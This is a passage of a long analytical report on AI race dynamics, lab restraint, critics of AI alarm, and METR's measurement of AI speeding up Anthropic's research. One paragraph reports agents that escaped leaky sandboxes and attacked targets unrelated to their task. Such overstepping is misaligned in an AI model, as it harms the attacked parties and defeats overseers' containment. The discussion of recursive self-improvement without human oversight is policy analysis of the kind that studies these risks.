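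The charge has more force against a slowdown than against audits. Slowing every lab equally would help whoever is ahead, which was Karpf's point about Anthropic. Ben Thompson (2026), a technology analyst, allows in *Frontier Overhangs* that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but says a slowdown would also help the frontier labs by giving them time to reduce the overhangs that rapid improvements in their models have created.

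Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile profile by an advocacy group, describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments whose policies have benefited the industry. His interests don't refute his argument about fixed costs, just as Anthropic's commercial position doesn't refute Amodei's argument about alignment.

### Doubts that current methods lead to superintelligence

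Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, rejects the alarm on technical grounds. He has argued for years that language models learn mainly from text, lack a good model of the physical world and plan poorly, so making them larger will not produce human-level intelligence. He called Amodei "deluded" in an October interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

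One of his best-known arguments is that a model's chance of error grows with the length of its answer. If a model has a small chance e of going wrong at each word and can never recover, an answer of n words has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being right. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each word, a 1,000-word answer would be right only 37 percent of the time.

The formula's weak point is its assumption that the model cannot recover from errors. An agent that runs its own code, sees an error and fixes it can finish much longer tasks than the formula suggests. VandeHei and Allen report that unreleased Claude models found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, which would be hard to do if long chains of reasoning inevitably failed. LeCun may still be right that present models understand the physical world badly, but an AI could do a great deal of damage through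 computers without being good at physical tasks.

*‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun also has a simpler explanation for the summer's rogue agents, which is that they escaped through leaks in their sandboxes, the sealed environments in which developers test AI systems. The leaks explain how the agents got out, but not why they attacked targets unrelated to their task. Even if poor containment were the whole explanation, it would hardly clear the labs, because running agents with hacking skills in an environment that does not hold them is a failure of precaution.

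The AI researcher Nathan Lambert has a milder doubt. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) fully expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large numbers of AI chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in nature. Researchers who watch AI take over the engineering may therefore be too quick to conclude that it will soon do the rest of their job. On this view, recursive self-improvement is real, but the need for good ideas will limit how far it goes.

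Newport, a computer scientist, also doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own. He describes an agent as an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer, and repeats. He considers most such agents fairly harmless, and cites an OpenAI review that found no high-severity incidents in tens of millions of records from coding agents. Yet the replies to Coxon made him angrier with the labs.

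He worries about agents with hacking tools, few or no restrictions on what they may do, and days to run without supervision. He thinks the labs should stop making these systems more powerful. By his reckoning, stopping would cost them essentially no revenue, so he suspects they continue because of an almost religious belief that superintelligence will save or destroy the world. The revenue claim is doubtful. Basu reports that OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent at its developer event in September, so it evidently sees a market for agents that work for long periods with little help.

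Newport shows that someone can reject the talk of superintelligence and still consider the labs reckless. He wrote that "you don't need superintelligence to create a super amount of harm". The risk of a serious cyberattack on hospitals or banks could meet the Model Penal Code's standard for recklessness even if there were no risk of extinction.

### Whether the warnings are hype

Critics were accusing AI companies of hype before the September warnings. When Anthropic wrote in June that the world should have the option of slowing down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* also quotes Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who said big AI companies were joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had noted that Claude wrote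 more than 80 percent of the code merged into its systems. Giansiracusa thought this showed that the technology was helpful, not that it had made a great leap.

Anthropic's warning alone is little evidence of whether the company believed it. The timing looked suspicious, because Anthropic published the warning days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public, and not long after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. A company that says its product may soon build its own successors is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. But a company that sincerely believed in the danger would have said much the same thing.

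Coxon's resignation is better evidence because, as Axios reported, he gave up his unvested Anthropic shares to leave. Sacks nevertheless suggested that the resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. That is hard to reconcile with Coxon giving up the shares and calling his own employer irresponsible. Giving them up is evidence that he was sincere, but it is much weaker evidence about the motives of executives who stayed.

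Those executives and their staff gained a great deal from the company's success. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI. In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo expected the listing to make many employees millionaires. Anthropic's prospectus had described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not strong evidence that the company meant it.

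Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its own speed limit. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that they had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before and were up about 8 percent at $98.85 in early trading on 30 November. Investors may have decided that a modest slowdown would not hurt the company, or would even help it. However, Anthropic announced its encryption discovery the same day, and the effects of the two announcements can't be separated using one morning's trading.

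OpenAI's conduct is just as ambiguous. Altman said the company would delay its own listing until it could make confident decisions about safety, but Basu notes that it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. The sceptics have interests at stake too. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun was raising $1 billion for a rival approach to AI, which would look more attractive if language models turned out to be a dead end.

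The companies' commercial motives are a reason to want independent evidence, but they do not show that the warnings are false. In the essay *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) argues that the expectation of imminent superintelligence should not be dismissed as the work of charlatans. Pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously, and many of them own no shares in AI companies.

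### Pacing for people who want fast progress

In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Venkatesh Rao (2026) argues that people who want rapid progress should support pacing, because "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The slogan adapts a saying from military training, where people who rush lose more time to mistakes than they save. Leicht's distinction between halting and pacing helps this argument. He considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, but thinks pacing leaves room to speed up when security and institutions can cope.

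Slowing down could save time by making a long ban less likely. Suppose, as an invented example, that at full speed there is a 20 percent chance of an accident so bad that governments ban frontier development for ten years. The expected loss is two years of progress. If slowing down delays progress by one year but reduces that chance to 5 percent, the expected loss is 1.5 years, six months less than at full speed. If it only reduces the chance to 15 percent, the expected loss is 2.5 years, and an accelerationist should prefer full speed.

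Anyone who accepts Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore has a reason to care even about accidents that kill few people, because they could lead to a long ban, which would also postpone the cures. LeCun, who is not worried about a catastrophe, would see no reason to give up the year.

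## Whether one lab's speed or restraint changes what others do

Rao's accelerationist gives up a year of progress to make a long ban less likely. A lab cannot make that trade alone, because an accident at a rival lab could still bring the ban. Other positions also depend on guesses about rivals. Häggström thinks a lab that stops may at least delay disaster. The race to the top works only if rivals copy a careful lab's safety practices more than its speed. Sacks assumes that Chinese developers would keep going whatever American developers did.

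If rivals would move at the same pace anyway, a lab changes little by speeding up or slowing down. The main exception is a lab that is clearly ahead. If it leads by three months and delays its next model by two, the new capabilities arrive two months later even if no rival reacts. If it delays by a year, a rival reaches them after three months, and the other nine months of delay achieve little unless rivals slow down too. A lab in fourth place has no lead, so its delay matters only if it changes what the others do.

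### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of how competition leads developers to cut precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

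A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 1. If A chose a safety level of 0.5, it would score 0.3. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it an almost 30 percent chance of success instead of none. So A has to cut its own safety to 0.2, where it scores 0.6 and B could only tie by dropping every precaution. A then wins, but with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

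With an enmity of 0.5, A can keep its safety at 0.4. B could overtake A by setting its own safety just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. But B gets the same payoff by letting A win, since it would have a 0.4 chance of a safe outcome that it values at 0.5. The chance of disaster falls to 60 percent, although neither team has become better at building AI. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

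Armstrong and colleagues assume that both teams adjust to each other, but their payoffs also imply what would happen if A refused to. If enmity is again 1 and A publicly fixes its safety at 0.3, B overtakes with a safety level just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 percent to slightly over 90. If A fixes its safety at 0.7, B can overtake with a level just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster drops to slightly over 50 percent. A little restraint by the leader is therefore worse than none, but a lot of restraint reduces the risk even though the leader loses, because B can then win without being so reckless.

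The danger also depends on what the teams know. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

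The risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they have less reason to cut precautions heavily. A leader that knows its rival is just behind will drop nearly all its precautions, and so will a team that knows only that it is weak. More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams, an enmity of 1 and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent.

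Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. In a similar spirit, OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping.

The model leaves out much that matters here. Teams choose only once, so a lab cannot see a rival behave well and follow its example, as the race to the top is meant to work. The model treats safety purely as a disadvantage, whereas in practice customers may prefer a reliable AI system and research can make precautions less burdensome. It also assumes that the winner takes everything, although several labs now sell similar systems, and that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every firm equally. The public,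 who would suffer most of the harm, have no payoff in the model.

Later models differ on whether fear of a catastrophe would stop a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race however large the catastrophe would be. They would all suffer it no matter who caused it, so it doesn't affect each player's choice between moving first and waiting. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms share a risk of disaster and choose how fast to advance. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. The results probably differ because of whether a lab believes its own slowdown would make it safer, since a lab that expects the disaster anyway has little reason to wait.

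Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. This is compatible with the older model's finding that ignorance is safest, because the teams in that model cannot make agreements. Firms that want to slow down together need to know that nobody is secretly ahead.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simulated race in which unsafe development was faster. Participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. A large company may not behave like a person playing a game, but the result suggests that a leader that pulls further ahead may make its rivals less careful, even if it takes every precaution itself.

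### Claude waits and ChatGPT does not

Anthropic, then a company of about 50 employees, finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes a team in awe of what it had made and a chief executive, Dario Amodei, who was worried about releasing it. Amodei decided not to release it. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he said that he had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time for safety work. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him as calling the decision "very commercially expensive". NDTV reports that Anthropic lost its chance to lead the market as a result, and that Claude came out in March 2023.

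OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint can have delayed the race by only a few months, and it may not have delayed it at all. One participant in an online discussion guessed, with about 30 percent confidence, that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly because someone there had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. This is speculation, but quiet restraint does have a weakness, because anyone who hears about a powerful model that a lab has trained and withheld still learns what is possible.

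Altman had the opposite theory of how rivals behave. He thought releasing a model would discourage others from releasing equally powerful ones and make it harder for new competitors to raise money. On 1 October 2022 he emailed OpenAI's board about releasing a model soon, "before Stability [AI] or someone else does". The email came out in Elon Musk's lawsuit against him, and Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes it on his blog. According to TechYes (2026), someone at OpenAI objected in an internal message to getting something out within weeks "at any cost" because of a rumour about Stability AI.

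ChatGPT's release two months later supports Amodei's theory much better than Altman's. ChatGPT was based on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI's business customers were already using, so its capabilities were not especially new, but the public could now try them for free. It reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023, and investors put money into its competitors.

Google had its own language models but had been slow to offer them to the public. After ChatGPT appeared, Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, just under ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan later wrote that Google and Microsoft added AI to everything "in a panicked race".

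Google's response to ChatGPT is the clearest case of one lab's speed changing what another did. Google quickly changed its own procedures because of ChatGPT's success. However, this is mostly evidence of how competition affects when companies release products, and weaker evidence of how it affects the speed at which they improve their models. Christiano has argued that people were underestimating language models and would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so if he is right, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by about three and a half months.

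### What OpenAI's forecasters expected from a delay

OpenAI studied whether its releases made others hurry. Its *GPT-4 System Card* defines "acceleration risk" as the danger that racing will lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It also asked forecasters with good track records how changing the launch's timing, publicity and marketing would affect concrete signs of acceleration.

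The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce acceleration. OpenAI released the model without the further delay and said recent launches had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect, particularly when a model makes new capabilities easy to use. It did not name ChatGPT, but that launch fits the description, since Altman had announced it in a low-key thread, calling it an early demo.

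OpenAI also looked at GPT-4's international effects and concluded that they would most likely come from increased demand for competing products in other countries.

These forecasts show that OpenAI knew its launch might speed up the race, which bears on the Model Penal Code's awareness requirement. They are much weaker evidence that the launch actually did so, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had waited until September 2023, the system card does not give the size of the predicted effect, and OpenAI called its forecasting methods experimental. The company may also have had good reasons to go ahead, such as learning from real use. But a lab that has commissioned such a forecast cannot easily claim that its timing makes no difference.

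### Toner's paper and Altman's objection

In October 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, by Helen Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels. Toner was then on OpenAI's board. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that will leave the sender worse off if it fails to follow through. Outsiders have little reason to believe a lab that merely announces its concern for safety, but they have more if it gives up revenue.

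Toner and her co-authors used the labs as one of three case studies. They thought the GPT-4 system card was a real signal of OpenAI's concern for safety, but that ChatGPT had overshadowed it by spurring competitors to speed up or bypass their own reviews. They said Anthropic had shown a willingness to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by delaying Claude.

Futurism, citing an email that the New York Times had seen, reports that Altman reprimanded Toner and said the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. He wrote that any criticism from a board member "carries a lot of weight". Toner defended the paper as an academic analysis. According to Fortune (2024), she later said that Altman had lied to other board members to try to push her out. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

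The board fired Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. Toner said the four directors who removed him had lost trust in him over several years, so the paper was not the only cause. The episode shows that Altman cared how OpenAI's caution compared with a rival's, but not that Anthropic's delay influenced anyone. Praise for the rival could in principle have led him to copy its practices, but his recorded reaction was to try to stop the criticism. A costly signal also has to be visible, and Anthropic's was not very visible in 2022, when a public announcement might have affected other labs' plans.

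### Claude 3 and the promise that may not have existed

Anthropic launched Claude 3 in March 2024 and announced that it "sets new industry benchmarks". This surprised people who thought the company had agreed not to release a model ahead of its competitors'. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Amodei had given Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen described a similar conversation with Amodei in October 2022. He took Amodei to mean that Anthropic would train frontier models for safety research, but release only its second-best ones and wait for someone else to move first.

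The post adds that this was never a firm public commitment, and some Anthropic employees have said it described the company's priorities at the time rather than a policy. A commenter on *Anthropic AI made the right call* nevertheless accused the company of misleading its investor. Others doubted that Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. On most tests it did only slightly better than the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and on some it did worse than a newer version of GPT-4.

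*Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative*, a post by Logan Riggs from the same month, gives arguments on both sides about the effect on OpenAI. With a smaller lead, OpenAI might spend less on alignment. But Riggs also believed that Anthropic's presence at the frontier had improved OpenAI's alignment research and safety commitments. OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-4o, about ten weeks after Claude 3. OpenAI was already releasing models regularly and might well have done this anyway, so the timing is weak evidence that Claude 3 sped up the release.

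The supposed promise could hardly have slowed Anthropic's rivals. They may not have known about an understanding between its chief executive and an investor, and they could not have held the company to it. The promise could still have mattered to people who invested in Anthropic or joined it because they believed the company would not add to the race.

### Safety research that also raises capabilities

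A lab can also speed up its rivals by publishing safety research that makes models more capable in general. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika call these side effects "capabilities externalities" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They want researchers to improve safety relative to capabilities, not just make models safer while also making them much more powerful. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by knowing more about the world, which is a gain in capability, or by reporting its beliefs more honestly. They want safety researchers to work on honesty.

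The longest argument about one technique concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 because he thought researchers needed a basic way to make models do what people want before they could study harder alignment problems. OpenAI later used RLHF to train ChatGPT.

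*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) defended that research against the charge that it had mainly sped up the race. Christiano argued that RLHF was not very important commercially at the time, and that companies would have developed it anyway once it became important. He expected safety researchers' accidental contribution to AI progress to be small, because they were a small part of the field and were not trying to make models more powerful. He also thought that avoiding RLHF would leave people underestimating AI for longer and make later progress more abrupt. He guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

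Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that ChatGPT alone had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, and that it succeeded mostly because of RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained on good example conversations would have had much the same effect. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and people had not noticed how good the earlier models were.

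Christiano compared a model trained with RLHF, which OpenAI had released a few days before ChatGPT, with an older, similar OpenAI model trained without it, and considered the difference real but modest. Habryka pointed to the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023, which became notorious for hostile replies. If Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as Gwern suspected, its behaviour suggested that RLHF was essential for a product people could sell. Another participant in the debate thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since the models may have differed in other ways.

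Christiano and Habryka's final estimates were closer than the tone of their argument suggested. Christiano thought OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka thought the investment it attracted had brought AGI forward by eight to sixteen weeks. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT had drawn in large companies that would be less careful than the existing labs, which an estimate in weeks does not capture.

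A commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did no harm but also no good. Christiano answered that "doing things sooner matters", since that is how most research has an effect. He is right, but the same applies to the harm. If RLHF arrived two years early, researchers had two more years to study its failures, and companies had two more years to sell products based on it. Both effects are smaller if someone else would have developed it later, but that doesn't show which is larger. Hendrycks and Mazeika are right to compare safety gains with capability gains, although nobody has a good way to measure either.

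### How closely rivals follow the leader

The number of AGI projects gives some support to the view that someone else will always continue if one lab holds back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries. But very few of them could afford to train a frontier model today, so only a few competitors affect how fast the frontier moves.

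The few labs at the frontier follow each other closely. In June 2026 the policy writer Dean Ball argued that a lab has only a few months after a release to earn back its costs before competitors catch up and profits shrink. He warned that "every week of delay" shortens that period (quoted in Willison, 2026). If the period lasts four months, a six-week delay would use up about a third of it. This assumes that rivals keep advancing during the delay. If they all waited six weeks too, the leader would earn its money later but lose much less of it.

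Most estimates of the American lead over China, like Sacks's six to nine months, are under a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. A single advance can spread faster. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model that anyone could download, four months later.

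Axios reported in July 2026 that American labs and policymakers feared a slowdown at home would let China take the lead, since downloadable Chinese models were closing the gap. Whether that would happen depends on why Chinese labs stay roughly the same distance behind. They may be copying what American labs have already shown to work, or making similar discoveries on their own. If the lead is seven months and American labs work at half speed for a year, Chinese labs advancing independently at their old pace would gain six months, cutting the lead to one. If they rely entirely on copying, they would slow down too, and the lead would not shrink.

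Chinese labs' progress probably depends partly on how fast American labs move. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. If Anthropic is right, American progress helps Chinese labs directly. But DeepSeek has also published original methods, and American limits on chip exports hold back Chinese labs however fast American labs move.

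Political reactions could matter as much as technical ones. In the standard argument for racing, each country is better off racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects to treating a rival's decision as fixed, because racing makes the other country more likely to race. It also argues that people overestimate what the winner would gain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to work together on safety research. Officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they thought the alternative was falling behind. None of this proves that China would slow down if America did, but Sacks's argument requires evidence that it would not.

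### Telling copied safety from copied speed

*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an otherwise critical account, acknowledges that other leading companies followed Anthropic in publishing safety frameworks. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This is the main evidence that safety practices spread between labs, but METR and several governments were asking the whole industry for such policies, so the other labs might have written them even if Anthropic had not. Some frameworks also contain clauses that depend on rivals' safeguards, which allow labs to copy their rivals' carelessness.

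Publishing a framework also demands less of a lab than holding back a model, so labs could easily copy each other's documents without slowing down. Better evidence for the race to the top would be rivals adopting a practice that slows them down or reduces their revenue, before any law requires it and without pressure from governments or customers. If they kept the practice after the leader dropped it, that would suggest they valued it for its own sake.

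Internal documents would also help. So far, there is more specific evidence that labs copy each other's speed than that they copy each other's caution. Altman's 2022 email names a competitor as a reason to move quickly. The nearest equivalent for safety is Amodei's story about recruits, which gives no names.

The autumn of 2026 is a better test than any earlier case because Anthropic publicly announced its six-week delay in pretraining its next model. If OpenAI and Google now delay their own training runs without a new law or a shared deadline, that will be fair evidence that restraint spreads. They could instead treat the six weeks as an opportunity to catch up.

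## How fast AI is speeding up AI research, and what each brake would buy

Rivals can do more with a six-week head start if their research is getting faster. Research at Anthropic, at least, sped up sharply in 2026, and AI probably caused most of the recent increase. The limit a lab should set on this speedup became the main line between fast and reckless development.

Amodei objects to only some uses of AI in AI research. In a passage of his November essay that Lifland quotes, he notes that companies have used models for years for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He calls only full recursive self-improvement, with no people involved, "dangerous and ill-advised." Kaplan also writes that labs must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight.

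Most of the standards in this dispute compare capability growth with safety progress, and automated research could quickly change how the two compare. A lab could keep getting faster without hiring anyone, while the people who check its work understood less and less of it. Much of this would happen before any release. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a model may already be helping to build its successor while the public knows only the previous generation. A test just before release would come too late to catch that.

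### The feedback loop and its limits

A lab trains a model, and its researchers use the model to write code and run experiments. They find better training methods sooner, so the next model arrives earlier and helps them more. Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months and each generation doubles the speed of research. The second then takes six months and the third takes three, and the lab could complete any number of generations in under two years. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the last, because researchers have already found the easy improvements, the two effects cancel out and every generation takes 12 months.

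Harder ideas are therefore one possible limit on the loop, and computing power is another. Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as to train the final model, so an AI system that proposes ten times as many experiments doesn't help much if the lab can run only twice as many.

Experiments also take time. If an idea takes two days to code and a week to test, and AI cuts the coding to almost nothing, the cycle shrinks from nine days to seven. The lab can run more experiments in parallel, but only if it has enough chips. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a process that nobody has sped up limit the pace of the whole. Anthropic reported in June that it had already hit such a limit, because its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

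Anthropic doubts that a shortage of brilliant ideas would stop the loop. It argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already good at that kind of work. This is a reasonable answer to people who think AI research depends on rare genius, but it doesn't show that ordinary improvements will stay as easy to find.

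### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's assessment is the best outside evidence on how fast AI is speeding up AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR carried it out. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team inside Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

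The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and according to Brinsa, METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

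METR also weighed evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. This wider range is a judgment about all the evidence and is separate from the statistical interval for the benchmark scores.

The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those with a clear goal and a gradable answer. AP (2026) reported more broadly that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR made no claim that broad, and it considers the link between its benchmark figures and wider abilities uncertain. The benchmarks are also running out of questions that are hard for the newest models, which makes those models harder to compare.

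A single jump could look like a lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that released models alone could support the view that Claude Mythos was one big step in otherwise steady progress. The scores of newer internal models make that view much harder to believe. A slow period before October 2025 would also exaggerate the later increase, and METR lists this among the ways it could be wrong.

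The early months of METR's comparison period may have been unusually slow, because the first reasoning models appeared partway through it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and linked it to reasoning models like o1. Performance on those three measures improved two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models. But the switch to reasoning models can't easily explain why progress sped up again a year later.

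### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80 percent. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

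The 80 percent is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". So the evidence so far is mostly of AI helping people do research faster.

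Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Because of the redactions, nobody outside the two organisations can check how METR reached that conclusion.

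Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since explaining exactly how a lab got faster could speed up its rivals. It also suits Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping trade secrets. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

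Full publication might not have settled the matter either. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. But other experts could have debated those interpretations. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

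### Anthropic's own threshold

Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above twofold matters because Anthropic set a threshold there. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains how Anthropic defines "dramatically accelerated progress" in the July version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The definition is met if Anthropic observes or expects capability gains at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also be plausibly due to automated research and not to more computing power or other inputs.

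Brinsa notes that Anthropic, in its public risk report in August, acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Anthropic was less definite in a private version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered a speed-up above two plausible. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

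METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Before listing its shares, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition of dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

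Cotra may well be right, but the public figures leave room for doubt. METR compared the past year's pace with the average over the previous 19 months. Anthropic's policy uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much, which could be higher. If that baseline was a third higher than METR's, a doubling on METR's measure would be only a 1.5-fold increase on Anthropic's.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

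Anthropic's June figures are more striking than METR's. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's main codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before the February 2025 preview of its coding tool, Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic said the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

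Writing code is also only one part of research. Someone has to choose a question, wait for the result and decide whether to believe it. Claude might write a thousand lines for an experiment that wasn't worth running. Some of the new code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them, but that doesn't mean Anthropic's next model arrived four years sooner.

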